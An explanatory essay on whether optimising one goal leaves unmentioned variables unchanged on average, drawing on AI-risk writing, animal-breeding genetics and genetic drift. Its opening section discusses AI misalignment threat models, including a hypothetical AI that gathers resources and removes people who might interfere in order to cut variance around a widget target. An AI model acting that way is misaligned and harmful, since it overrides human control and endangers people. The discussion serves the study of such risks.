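# When optimising one goal leaves other things unchanged on average

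## What it means for an optimiser to leave a variable unchanged in expectation

An optimiser is a process that searches among options for one that scores as high as possible on some measure, called its objective. Examples include a breeder choosing which cows to mate, a firm raising its profit, and a computer program adjusting a neural network. The objective usually covers only a small part of the world. A breeder's record of milk yields, for example, contains nothing about the colour of the cows. It is not obvious how successful optimisation should affect colour, or anything else outside the objective.

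In *Of myths and moonshine*, a much-quoted comment on the website Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people who care about one of those variables may strongly dislike the result. He compared this to King Midas, who got what he asked for and not what he wanted. The comment was part of a discussion of *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had called the fear of a machine takeover a mythology.

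Russell presented his sentence as a warning, not a theorem. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, quotes him as saying that "there is no need for a proof, just a convincing argument" for a more than infinitesimal danger. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) comes closer to describing a mechanism. In a passage quoted by the blog post *Russell’s Human Compatible*, machines with a fixed objective acquire every resource that helps them achieve it as their intelligence and reach grow. Whatever used those resources before would then have to do without them. That is a reason to expect extremes in some circumstances, but Russell's use of "often" in 2014 leaves open what happens in others.

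### Baselines, and three meanings of "unchanged"

An unmentioned variable is a feature of the world whose value does not enter the objective. Whether it has changed depends on the baseline, and two are in common use, the variable's value when optimisation began and the value it would have now without the optimiser. Suppose a manager maximises the output of a mill beside a town's lake. The lake was 8 metres deep when the mill opened and is 8 metres deep now, but without the mill the townspeople would have kept raising their dam and it would now be 9 metres deep. The depth is unchanged relative to the first baseline and a metre lower relative to the second.

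*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) measures a person's loss relative to the initial state of the world. It also describes an earlier proposal, by Armstrong and Levinstein, to compare the world with one in which the AI agent had never existed. The second comparison seems better for assigning blame, because it does not attribute to the optimiser a drought that would have happened anyway. But nobody can observe the world without the optimiser, so someone has to model it.

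Saying that a variable is "unchanged" can also be a stronger or weaker claim. Let Y be the variable's value with the optimiser at work and B its baseline value, both uncertain.

- The variable is unchanged exactly if Y = B in every possible outcome.
- It is unchanged in distribution if Y and B have the same probabilities of taking each value, even though Y and B may differ on a given occasion.
- It is unchanged in expectation if the averages agree: E[Y] = E[B].

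A variable that is exactly unchanged is also unchanged in distribution, and a variable that is unchanged in distribution is also unchanged in expectation, provided that the averages exist. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose rain alone leaves the lake at 7 or 9 metres with equal chance, for an average of 8. If the mill swapped these levels, so that wet years ended at 7 metres and dry years at 9, every year's level would change but the distribution would not. If the mill instead drained the lake completely in one case out of five and filled it to its 10-metre brim in the other four, the distribution would change but the average would still be 8 metres. Every outcome would then be at a limit, so Russell's claim and a claim about an unchanged average can both be true of the same variable.

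How much comfort there is in an unchanged average depends on what people want from the lake. If the harm grows with the squared distance from 8 metres, then the expected harm is

E[(Y − 8)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − 8)².

The last term is zero with or without the mill, but the variance is 1 with rain alone and 16 with the mill. The choice of scale also matters, because a lake can keep the same average depth while its average volume changes.

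### Indifference

Let x be the mill's output and y the depth of the lake, each between 0 and 10, and let the objective be U(x, y) = x. Then U(10, 0) = U(10, 8) = U(10, 10) = 10. The objective is indifferent to y only in the sense that any two options with the same output get the same score. This can be reassuring, since the manager has no reason to change the lake's depth for its own sake, but also threatening, since he has no reason to preserve it, so indifference alone doesn't determine how deep the lake ends up.

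Suppose the mill runs on electricity from elsewhere, so any output x can go with any lake depth y, and the starting point is x = 2 and y = 8. All points with x = 10 are now equally good, so the final depth depends on the search procedure. A method that moves only in the direction that raises output leaves the depth at 8. A method that tries random points and keeps the one with the highest output ends at an arbitrary depth, 5 on average. A method that checks only the corners of the range ends at a depth of 0 or 10.

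The ties disappear if the physics changes. If the mill consumes lake water, so that x + y can be at most 10, full output requires an empty lake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result of this kind for variables under a shared constraint. If the mill instead runs on falling water, a fuller lake means more output, so the manager will fill it completely. The objective is x in every version of the example, so indifference to y alone doesn't predict whether y will be preserved or pushed to an extreme. That also depends on the constraints, the causal links and how the optimiser searches.

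How unusual a result the objective calls for also matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says it is "not immediately obvious" that Russell's sentence is true. The post imagines an AI that can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and vastly more by controlling the universe. An AI that maximises the number of widgets gains from taking control of everything, but one with a target of 15 can apparently just build them efficiently and leave the rest of the world alone.

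Most of this comfort disappears in the post's next example. If the system has the utility −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and random events disturb production, its expected utility is −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)². This is the lake identity with the sign reversed. Once ordinary good management has brought the average to 15, the system can improve its score only by reducing the variance. The modest target for v therefore gives it a reason to push the variance towards zero, which it could do by building excess capacity, controlling its suppliers, or removing people who might interfere. The argument assumes a noisy world and a system able to act on a large scale. How far a weak system would go is a separate question.

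### Kept, reset or driven to a limit

Roughly three things can happen to a variable that the goal doesn't mention. It can keep its baseline value, which for the lake is 8 metres if we ignore the rain and any further work on the dam. The optimiser can drive it to a limit, 0 or 10 metres. Or the variable can be reset to a generic value unrelated to its history, as when a random search leaves the lake at 5 metres on average. Discussions of the extremes tend to skip this last possibility. Whether a reset changes the variable's expected value depends on where the variable was before. If the lake had always stood at some arbitrary depth, averaging 5 metres, a new arbitrary depth would leave the average unchanged. But the townspeople had built a dam that kept the lake at 8 metres, so a reset lowers its expected depth by 3 metres.

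In an essay from his series on otherness and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out an argument that extreme optimisation ends in this sort of reset. Two goals may agree well over the familiar range of options, but an optimiser that pushes the slightly wrong goal very hard searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down. A top score on the wrong goal is then no evidence about the right one, so the expected true value of the chosen option is just the average over the space. Carlsmith does not think this is an airtight case that goals must be exactly right, and he notes that much more needs to be said about when and why the agreement breaks down. For instance, if the mill uses the lake water as its raw material, full output is very good evidence that the lake is empty, which is worse than the result expected from a random choice.

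*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the idea of a generic outcome to measure how bad a misaligned agent's results are. Comparing those results with the best possible result does not distinguish harm from a missed opportunity. The worst possible result is also a poor benchmark, because it is what a malicious agent would aim for, and the usual worry is about an agent that does damage as a by-product. The paper therefore defines two other reference points.

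The *baseline value* is the expected value, by the designer's own preferences, of the course of events with no agent deployed. The *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a course of events that is statistically independent of those preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one described by the shortest computer program. Both values are averages over the designer's uncertainty, including uncertainty about their own preferences, which people could in principle write down in full but have not had time to. An agent's performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value down to the orthogonal value. If a robot knocks over a vase, for example, its performance falls only slightly below the baseline.

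In a toy world that illustrates the definitions, the state is a position on a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. The designer's reward rises near the best cell and falls near the worst. Before anyone specifies which cells these are, each is equally likely to be anywhere, so the average reward of any given cell is zero. A path chosen without information about the designer's preferences therefore has an expected value of zero, whether it moves at random or stays in one cell for ever.

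The actual starting position does carry such information. Marklund and colleagues place it near the best cell to represent past human effort, and they let it drift closer over time if no agent interferes, to represent continuing effort. With their parameters, the baseline value is about 7.8. The starting position would be worth 4.1 if it stayed put, and the remaining 3.7 comes from the further improvement people would have made.

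These figures also show how much the choice of baseline matters. An agent that froze the grid world would leave everything unchanged and collect 4.1, which is nearly half of the way down from the value in the world without the agent to the orthogonal value. The parameters are arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges for its choice of distributions, so the fraction has no meaning outside the example. But freezing a world that people are still improving does leave them worse off than they would be without the agent.

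The harm in a value of zero is hard to see on a grid, so the paper turns to the building game Minecraft, where a designer has spent a long time building a city. The world has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. If every cell is filled at random, the chance of getting a park or a decent building is negligible. Another very simple distribution puts air in every cell. The city is gone in both worlds, though neither distribution was chosen to remove it. An outcome unrelated to what people value can undo what they have built because most arrangements of the world contain nothing that took work to make, and people have spent their effort moving away from most arrangements. The world of air also shows that a generic state may lie at a limit, since it contains zero buildings. By the same reasoning, the orthogonal value is much better than the worst case. If the designer hated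 buildings shaped like giant spiders, a random world would almost certainly contain none of those either.

The paper argues informally that every sufficiently simple distribution is this bad. By its count, a program that computes the random distribution takes 12 symbols, and it seems very unlikely that a program that short could describe a city. One could contrive a programming language in which the best city is the simplest state, but the paper excludes such languages as pathological. It also concedes that the baseline value can fall below the orthogonal value if the world starts in a bad state and people keep making it worse.

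The definition does not imply that a misaligned agent will end up at the orthogonal value. Designers usually build some knowledge of their preferences into an agent, so its behaviour is not independent of those preferences. An agent that competes with people for resources could also produce an outcome worse than a random world.

Four conditions might keep an unmentioned variable at its baseline on average. One is independence, where the options that score well on the objective are no different, on average, in the other variable. For example, a breeder may select cows for milk when the genes for milk have no connection with colour. Another is separate resources, where progress on the objective uses up nothing that the variable depends on, as with the mill that has its own electricity. Limited or noisy optimisation might also be enough, because an optimiser that settles for a fairly good option,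 or picks with a large random error, is less likely to reach unusual options where other variables take unusual values. The last is an anchor to the status quo, where the optimiser either starts from the present state and moves only where the objective improves, or is penalised for disturbing its surroundings.

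## Breeding animals for one trait: when selection leaves other traits alone

A breeder who wants more milk chooses which animals become parents but doesn't change the animals themselves. If the herd's average coat colour also changes, either the chosen parents differed in colour from the rest of the herd or the calves differ systematically from their parents. George Price expressed these two sources of change in an equation in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from little more than definitions.

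Give each parent a label i. Let qᵢ be its share of the parent population, zᵢ its value of some trait, and qᵢ′ the share of the next generation that descends from it. (A calf has two parents, so strictly the shares count successful eggs and sperm, each of which comes from one animal.) The parent's relative fitness is wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ. An animal with w = 2 has twice the average success, an animal without offspring has w = 0, and the average of w is always 1. Finally, let Δzᵢ be the average value of the animal's offspring minus its own value. With E for an average over the parents, the mean of the trait in the next generation is

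Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) = E[wz] + E[wΔz].

Subtracting the original mean leaves E[wz] − E[z] + E[wΔz]. Because E[w] = 1, the first two terms equal E[wz] − E[w]E[z], which is the definition of the covariance of w and z. So

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E[wΔz].

The covariance is the part of the change that comes from selection, and the other term is the part that comes from transmission. The mean therefore stays put if the trait has no covariance with fitness and if offspring don't differ systematically from the parents that produce them. (It would also stay put if the two terms happened to cancel, but nobody should count on that.)

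Nothing in the derivation is specific to animals. Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, notes that z could be the cash flow of businesses competing for market share. It could also be the square of a trait, which lets us track the variance as well as the mean.

Van Veelen and colleagues find the equation empty, and compare it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. In reply, Gardner agrees that it is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but he thinks it valuable as a general definition of selection. For a variable outside the breeder's objective, the identity shows which quantity has to be zero for selection to leave the variable's average unchanged. Whether that quantity is zero in a real herd depends on the herd's biology. Gardner also gives a version that averages over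 luck in reproduction by replacing each parent's actual fitness with its expected fitness. This removes random drift from the average, although drift can still change a single herd substantially.

### Why zero correlation is not enough

Suppose a breeder selects animals only by their milk score x, and each animal also has some other trait y. Four animals have (x, y) values of (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), so the mean of y is 2. If the breeder keeps the two animals with x = 3, one has y = 1 and the other has y = 3, so the mean of y is still 2.

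If the pool is instead (1, 1), (1, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 3), the mean of y is again 2, but the animals with x = 3 have y = 2 and y = 3, so keeping them raises the mean to 2.5. The Price equation gives the same increase of 0.5. The two kept animals have w = 2 and the others have w = 0, so Cov(w, y) = (2·2 + 2·3)/4 − 2 = 0.5.

Selecting for x can change the mean of y even when the two traits are uncorrelated. In a pool of three animals with (x, y) values of (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1), both traits have a mean of 0, and their correlation is 0 because the products xy are −1, 0 and 1. Keeping only the animal with the highest x moves the mean of y from 0 to 1, but keeping the top two moves it to −0.5, so the direction of the change depends on how strict the breeder is. This can happen because correlation measures straight-line association, and the relation in this pool is V-shaped. If fitness rises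 in a straight line with x, zero correlation is enough to keep the mean of y unchanged. For example, it stays at 0 if the three animals, in order of increasing x, contribute offspring in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3.

Mean independence, a stronger condition, is necessary and sufficient for the average of y to stay the same under every selection rule based on the selected trait. It means that m(x), the average of y among animals with score x, is the same at every score. If an animal's expected fitness w(x) depends only on x, then Cov(w, y) is the average of w(x) × (m(x) − E[y]). Under mean independence, m(x) − E[y] is always zero, so no rule based on x can change the average of y. If m(x) varies, it is above the herd average at some score, and a breeder who kept only the animals with that score would raise the average of y.

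Keeping only the top scorers doesn't weaken the condition on m(x) if the cut-off could be anywhere. If the average of y above every possible cut-off equals the herd average, then so does the average between any two neighbouring cut-offs, which is m(x). A weaker condition is enough only if the breeder commits to a particular cut-off in advance.

Mean independence guarantees only that selecting on x leaves the average of y unchanged. In a pool of four animals with (x, y) values (1, 2), (1, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the mean of y is 2 at both values of x, so keeping only the animals with x = 3 leaves it at 2. But half the original animals had y = 2, and none of the kept ones do. The proof also assumes that y does not itself affect which animals breed, which is false for a trait like fertility, since an infertile cow has no calves however much milk she gives.

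### How genes tie traits together

A cow may give a lot of milk because she had good feed, and her calves will not inherit the feed. Breeders therefore concentrate on additive genetic variance, the part of the variation among animals that comes from the summed effects of the genes they pass on. For two traits, the multivariate breeder's equation, as set out in the textbook chapter LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, is

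R₁ = V₁β₁ + V₁₂β₂

R₂ = V₂β₂ + V₁₂β₁.

R₁ and R₂ are the changes in the two means over a generation, V₁ and V₂ are the additive genetic variances, and V₁₂ is the additive genetic covariance. The selection gradient β₁ is the change in fitness per unit of trait 1 with the other trait held constant, and β₂ is the same for trait 2. For any number of traits, the equation becomes R = Gβ, where the matrix G holds all the genetic variances and covariances and β lists the gradients. If nobody selects on trait 2, then β₂ = 0 and R₂ = V₁₂β₁, which geneticists call a correlated response. The argument about pools needed mean independence, but this equation needs only a covariance because quantitative geneticists usually assume that the genetic values follow a joint bell curve, in which zero covariance implies full independence.

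An experiment on stalk-eyed flies, which carry their eyes on the ends of long stalks, shows a clear correlated response. The biologist Gerald Wilkinson bred two populations for long eye-stalks relative to body length and two for short ones. In each generation he chose the 10 most extreme males out of 50 but picked the females at random, and he kept two more populations as controls. After ten generations, the males' average ratio was 1.29 in the long-stalk lines and 1.14 in the short-stalk lines. The females' ratios had also diverged, to 0.90 and 0.82, although only the males had been selected.

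A genetic covariance can even outweigh selection in the opposite direction. Of 634 medium ground finches measured in 1976, only 15% survived to 1977. Selection favoured heavy birds with deep bills and, once the analysis allowed for those two traits, slightly favoured shorter bills. Bill length nevertheless rose from 10.63 to 10.95 mm in the next generation, because its high genetic correlations with weight (0.95) and bill depth (0.90) made it increase along with them.

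*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) describes two sources of such correlations. One is pleiotropy, where a single gene affects several traits. This is probably common for production traits, because growth and milk depend on many metabolic processes that also serve other functions. The other is linkage, where separate genes lie close together on the same chromosome, so they tend to be inherited together. Linkage is less durable than pleiotropy because the reshuffling of chromosomes slowly separates neighbouring genes over the generations. Mating patterns can also create a correlation between unrelated genes. In the LibreTexts account, females that prefer long tails mate with long-tailed males, and their offspring inherit both the preference and the long tail.

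Breeders can't infer a genetic correlation just from how traits vary together in their animals, because shared feed, disease or weather also makes traits vary together. Rauw and colleagues point out that the environmental correlation can even have the opposite sign to the genetic one. Estimates of genetic correlations are imprecise. They also differ between populations because the correlations depend on how common each gene variant is. Selection changes how common the variants are, so a correlation measured at the start of a breeding programme may not hold throughout. The breeder's equation also rests on causal assumptions. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque, 2022) illustrates this with birds whose good condition makes them both lay early and raise more young, so their laying dates don't shift as the equation predicts.

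### Side effects in farm animals

Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 references on the undesirable side effects of breeding for high production in meat poultry, pigs and dairy cattle. The best of this evidence compares a selected line with a control line, which researchers keep under the same conditions but breed without selection. A control line is about as close as anyone can get to observing what would have happened without selection.

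The effects are largest in poultry. A natural outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease, killed 11.8% of turkeys from a line selected for high body weight and 1.6% of the control birds. Among chickens, 9.7% of a 1991 commercial meat strain died by 42 days, against 2.2% of a 1957 random-bred line. A leg cartilage defect affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the others. The two chicken lines came from different original populations, so selection may not account for the whole gap. Male turkeys have become so heavy that they injure the hens when they mate, and breeders now rely on artificial insemination.

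Results in pigs are less consistent. In one experiment, 29.5% of boars selected for fast lean growth had weak forelegs, compared with 18.4% in the control line, but the effect was smaller in young females. Another experiment found no significant effect on front-leg soundness after five generations of selection for growth. Selection impaired reproduction in some studies but not in others.

Dairy cows selected for milk seem to be at greater risk of mastitis (an infection of the udder), ketosis (a metabolic disorder) and leg problems. They also seem to have fewer ovarian cysts and displaced stomachs, so selecting for one trait can improve others. Some traits apparently don't change. In an experiment with 29 selected and 23 unselected Holsteins, selection for milk lowered insulin and raised growth hormone but left two other hormones, prolactin and thyroxine, unchanged. With only 52 cows, though,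 a modest change could easily have gone undetected.

These results can't be used to estimate how often an unselected trait changes, because Rauw and colleagues were looking for harmful side effects. The results fit the breeder's equation better when species are compared. Poultry breeders selected very intensely, almost entirely for body weight, and poultry have short generations. Pig and cattle breeders selected less intensely, for more traits and over fewer generations. Rauw and colleagues expect the side effects in other species to grow if breeders keep selecting for production alone.

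### Milk yield and cow fertility

Dairy cattle breeding is the closest thing to a large trial of leaving a trait out of the breeding goal and then adding it. According to Oltenacu and Broom (2010), in *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield*, average American milk production per cow rose by 5,997 kg between 1957 and 2007, and genetic change accounted for 3,390 kg of that. Fertility fell over much of the same period. In 143 American herds, inseminations per conception rose from 2.0 in 1980 to more than 3.5 in 2000. In Britain, the share of cows that became pregnant at the first attempt fell from 56% in 1975–1982 to about 40% in 1995–1998.

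Worse feeding or management could have caused a decline like this without any genetic change. Virginia Cooperative Extension (2005), a university advisory service, estimates that Holstein pregnancy rates fell by about 9 percentage points over 40 years and attributes 5 to 6 of those points to genetic change. Selection programmes did not include fertility during those years, and the service calls the decline in fertility a correlated response.

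VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, measured the genetic link between milk yield and fertility in records of about a million Holsteins. They used days open, the time from calving to the next pregnancy, so a higher number means lower fertility. Its genetic correlation with milk yield was 0.38. The correlation between the cows' observed days open and milk yield was only 0.11, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the risk that breeding for milk would reduce fertility.

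The heritability of days open, meaning the share of its variance that comes from additive genetic differences, was just 0.037. Low figures of this kind were one reason why the United States did not routinely evaluate bulls for their daughters' fertility. But a trait with low heritability can still change a good deal if it varies a lot. A standard formula, given by Rauw and colleagues, predicts the correlated response in trait 2 per generation of selection on trait 1:

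CR₂ = i h₁ h₂ r_g σ₂.

Here i is the intensity of selection, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r_g is the genetic correlation and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. If breeders choose parents that average one standard deviation above the herd in milk, i = 1. The heritability of milk in the same data was 0.264, and a closely related measure of fertility had a standard deviation of 75 days. The formula gives 1 × 0.51 × 0.19 × 0.38 × 75, or about 2.8 extra days open per generation. VanRaden and colleagues count 4 days as one percentage point of pregnancy rate, so eight such generations would remove between 5 and 6 points. The agreement with the Virginia figure is partly luck, because real breeders didn't select with this intensity or by this simple method. Still, the measured correlation is big enough to explain the decline.

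Controlled experiments support the link less consistently. In one experiment, after 20 years of selection for milk, 10 selected Holsteins averaged 217 days open and 10 unselected ones averaged 74. In a much larger experiment with Jerseys, the corresponding averages were 110 and 99 days. A third, with 625 observations on Holsteins, found no significant difference in how days open changed over 16 years.

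Until 1994 the main American breeding index, which combines a bull's genetic merits into a single number, focused on production. It then added productive life, a measure of longevity. This selected for fertility indirectly, since farmers tend to cull cows that fail to conceive, and VanRaden and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −0.59 between days open and productive life. In August 2003 the index added daughter pregnancy rate. Its weight was 7% of the total emphasis, according to VanRaden and Seykora in the Department of Agriculture's notice of the change. The combined weight of milk, fat and protein fell from 62% to 55%, according to Virginia Cooperative Extension (2003), which expected yields to keep rising, but slightly more slowly.

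*Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, an article in the trade magazine Ag Proud, says that the fall in pregnancy rates slowed in the mid-1990s and began to reverse in the early 2000s, and credits the broader breeding goals. Adding fertility to the index in 2003 cannot explain the first part of the recovery, because the daughters of bulls chosen under that index could not have calved until some years later. The early gains must have come from selection for longevity, better management, or both.

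Treated cases of mastitis in Norway followed the same pattern, rising from 0.15 per cow per year in 1975 to 0.44 in 1994 and then falling to 0.23 in 2002. Oltenacu and Broom take the decline as evidence that including mastitis resistance in the breeding goal worked, though the number of treated cases also depends on how readily farmers call the vet.

The breeder's equation can be used to calculate how much gain in milk is lost by keeping fertility constant. Setting R₂ = 0 requires β₂ = −(V₁₂/V₂)β₁, so the breeder must include fertility in the index and select against the side effect. If breeders knew every animal's genetic value exactly and selected equally hard overall, then with a genetic correlation of 0.38, keeping fertility constant would multiply the gain in milk by √(1 − 0.38²) ≈ 0.925, a loss of about 7.5%. In practice the loss is larger, because fertility has a heritability of 0.04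 and is hard to select for accurately. Still, when the correlation is moderate, breeders can improve one trait considerably without sacrificing the other.

### A limited supply of energy

None of this explains why so many of the correlations are unfavourable. Rauw and colleagues favour an explanation based on limited resources, which the geneticist J. M. Rendel suggested in 1963 and Goddard and Beilharz developed into the Resource Allocation Theory in 1977. An animal has limited energy and nutrients, and whatever it uses for one process it cannot use for another.

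Suppose a cow has resources T and puts a fraction s of them into milk, which leaves (1 − s)T for reproduction, immune defence and everything else. Milk yield and the resources left over will be positively correlated if cows differ mainly in T, and negatively correlated if they differ mainly in s. Selection for milk can increase both T and s, but once feed or gut size limits T, any further gain has to come from a larger s. Rauw and colleagues think traits outside the breeding goal will most likely lose resources first. That seems right, because taking resources from a trait inside the goal would lower the animal's score on that goal.

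Dairy cows in early lactation fit this account well. They cannot eat enough to cover the energy in their milk, so they draw on their body reserves. Selection for milk raises appetite too, but Oltenacu and Broom report a genetic correlation of only 0.46 to 0.65 between yield and feed intake, so the energy gap widens as yields increase. In one experiment, 219 cows from a line selected for milk fat and protein were thinner than 158 controls, averaging 2.39 against 2.54 on a five-point fatness scale. A severe energy shortage may also reduce fertility, since it appears to disrupt the hormone that triggers ovulation.

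As the theory would also predict, a review by Nebel and McGilliard, which Rauw and colleagues cite, found little or no association between milk yield and fertility in data from before 1970, but more frequent reports of a conflict in studies after 1975. If cows once had energy to spare, a breeder who checked for side effects in the 1960s could have found none and still caused them later. However, herd management changed over the same years, and these were associations in ordinary herds, so they do not isolate the effect of genetics.

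Studies of poultry provide further but uneven support. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis by Van der Most and colleagues in which selection for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function. But Rauw and colleagues cite work that found weaker antibody responses in fast-growing chickens and little or no difference in the cells of the non-adaptive immune system. Behaviour is harder to reconcile with the theory. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* describes hens with high feed efficiency that showed less escape and aggressive behaviour, as would be expected if they were saving energy for eggs. However, it also describes hens selected for egg production that became more aggressive than unselected ones.

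Some side effects of selection come from overeating. Roberts, in *Side Effects of Selection in Laboratory Animals*, describes mice selected for body weight, which often become fat as they age. Roberts suggests that fast early growth requires a large appetite, which does not shrink enough when lean growth slows. Meat chickens have a similar problem. When researchers force-fed day-old chicks, those from a line selected for low weight could take in 150% more than they ate voluntarily, while those from the high-weight line could take in no more than they were already eating. Excess weight reduces the fertility of breeding hens. More feed might help a dairy cow that is short of energy, but farmers have to hold down the weight of meat chickens kept for breeding.

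## A neutral gene in a finite population: an unchanged average with extreme outcomes

Averaging over luck in reproduction removes random drift from the Price equation. Drift does not change a neutral gene's expected frequency, but given enough time it drives the actual frequency to 0 or 1 in every finite population.

A gene variant is neutral if carrying it doesn't affect an animal's survival or reproduction. Its frequency can still change, because some animals happen to leave more offspring than others and because a parent passes on a random one of its two copies of each gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* compares this to a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large sample will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may not.

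The Wright-Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher, adds reproduction to the urn. The population stays at N animals, each with two copies of the gene, so there are always 2N copies. The next generation is formed by drawing a copy at random, noting its variant, putting it back, and repeating until there are 2N new copies. If a fraction p of the old copies are variant A, each draw gives A with probability p. The number of A copies in the new generation therefore has a binomial distribution with mean 2Np, and the expected frequency of A is 2Np/2N = p.

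For instance, if five animals carry ten copies of the gene and three are A, the expected number of A copies in the next generation is also three. But the chance of getting exactly three is 27%, and the chance that A disappears in that generation is 2.8% (0.7¹⁰).

### Every population ends at 0 or 1

Let p₀ be the starting frequency and pₜ the frequency after t generations. Each generation's expected frequency equals the previous generation's actual frequency, so E[pₜ₊₁] = E[pₜ], and therefore E[pₜ] = p₀ for every t. The frequency still has no tendency to return to its starting point. If chance raises it from 0.3 to 0.4, the expected frequency in every later generation is 0.4.

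Without new mutations, the frequency of A stays at 0 once the population has lost A, and at 1 once every copy is A (geneticists then say that A is fixed). From any other frequency, the chance of reaching 0 or 1 in the next generation is at least 2 × (½)²ᴺ. This bound is tiny in a large population, but it is the same in every generation, so the frequency eventually reaches 0 or 1 with probability 1.

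The constant average determines u, the probability that A becomes fixed. The final expected frequency is u × 1 + (1 − u) × 0 = u, which must equal the starting frequency, p₀. If p₀ is 0.3, A becomes fixed in 30% of populations and disappears from the other 70%. The mean is still 0.3, though no population has that frequency any more. By the same rule, a new neutral mutation in a population of 100 animals has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming fixed, as Frozen Evolution's *The probability of a new mutation becoming fixed* points out.

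LibreTexts' *Genetic Drift and Neutral Diversity* simulates 40 genes that start at 30% in a population of 50 animals. Some drift up and some down until they are fixed or lost, but their expected average frequency doesn't change. In a set of 40, about 12 should end up fixed, give or take three, so the observed average will only be close to 30%.

Peter Buri observed the same process in fruit flies in an experiment published in 1956. According to lecture slides from the University of Mainz (2013), he followed 105 populations of 16 flies each for 19 generations and counted the copies of an eye-colour variant. The variant started at a frequency of 0.5 in every population. A textbook figure from Macmillan shows that the populations diverged and became fixed for one variant or the other.

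A gene's extreme frequency is therefore poor evidence that selection favoured it. The land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* is mostly yellow in some places and mostly pink or brown in others, and biologists have argued since the 1950s about how much of this pattern is due to selection and how much to drift.

### How quickly diversity disappears

A convenient measure of diversity is H = 2p(1 − p), the chance that two randomly drawn copies are of different variants. Two copies drawn from the new generation descend from the same parental copy with probability 1/2N, in which case they must be identical. Otherwise they are like two random draws from the old generation, and differ with probability Hₜ. On average, then,

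Hₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/2N) Hₜ.

In a population of 50, diversity falls by 1% per generation on average, so a starting value of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 halves in about 69 generations. In a population of a million, halving takes about 1.4 million generations. Population size determines how fast the gene approaches being lost or spreading to everyone, but it doesn't change the odds of either outcome.

Diversity lost within populations becomes differences between them. Because E[pₜ] never changes, the average of 2pₜ(1 − pₜ) equals 2p₀(1 − p₀) − 2Var(pₜ). So as the average diversity within populations falls, the variance among them rises, from 0 at the start to 0.21 when pₜ has reached 0 or 1 in every population.

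### A favourable mutation on the same chromosome

The model so far includes no optimisation. Now suppose a useful mutation appears in another gene on the same chromosome as A. Natural selection has no goals, but it spreads variants that lead to more offspring, and A doesn't affect the number of offspring. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, worked out what happens to the neutral gene.

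The simplest case is complete linkage, where parents always pass on the two genes together. The mutation first appears on a single chromosome, which carries either A or the alternative variant, a. As the descendants of that chromosome take over the population, its neutral variant rises to 100%. If A has a frequency of 0.3, the mutation arises beside A with probability 0.3 and beside a with probability 0.7. Before the mutation arises, the expected final frequency of A is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. *The effect of hitch-hiking on neutral genealogies* notes that the only randomness in the 1974 analysis is which neutral variant the mutation first occurs with.

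Even favourable mutations usually die out by chance while they are rare. In Maynard Smith and Haigh's simulations, a mutation with a 10% advantage died out in 352 of 424 runs. But A doesn't affect whether the mutation survives, so counting only the successful mutations doesn't change the expected frequency of A.

These are the same odds as under drift, but the change is much faster. LibreTexts' *The Effects of Linked Selection* gives the time for a favourable mutation to take over as about 4 ln(2N)/s generations, where s is its advantage. With a million animals and an advantage of 1%, that is roughly 5,800 generations, whereas two neutral copies typically last shared an ancestor 2 million generations ago. The chapter also describes an HIV patient in whom a drug-resistant mutation spread within 161 days of starting treatment. In the later sample, a single version of the surrounding genetic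 sequence had taken over and little diversity remained.

A large population reduces drift because chance differences in reproduction largely cancel out. It reduces the effect of hitch-hiking much less, because the frequency of A in the whole population depends on where one mutation happened to arise. *Genetic drift in an infinite population* (Gillespie, 2000) shows that repeated sweeps of this kind produce random changes resembling drift at a closely linked neutral gene.

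Antarctic krill may be an example. The University of Utah lecture *What is “Genetic Draft”?* (2024) puts their number at 10¹⁴ or more. It conservatively estimates that the balance between mutation and drift should make their mitochondrial DNA, which does not recombine, over 300,000 times more diverse than it is. The lecture suggests that favourable mutations keep removing the diversity as they spread, but adds that the full explanation is not yet understood.

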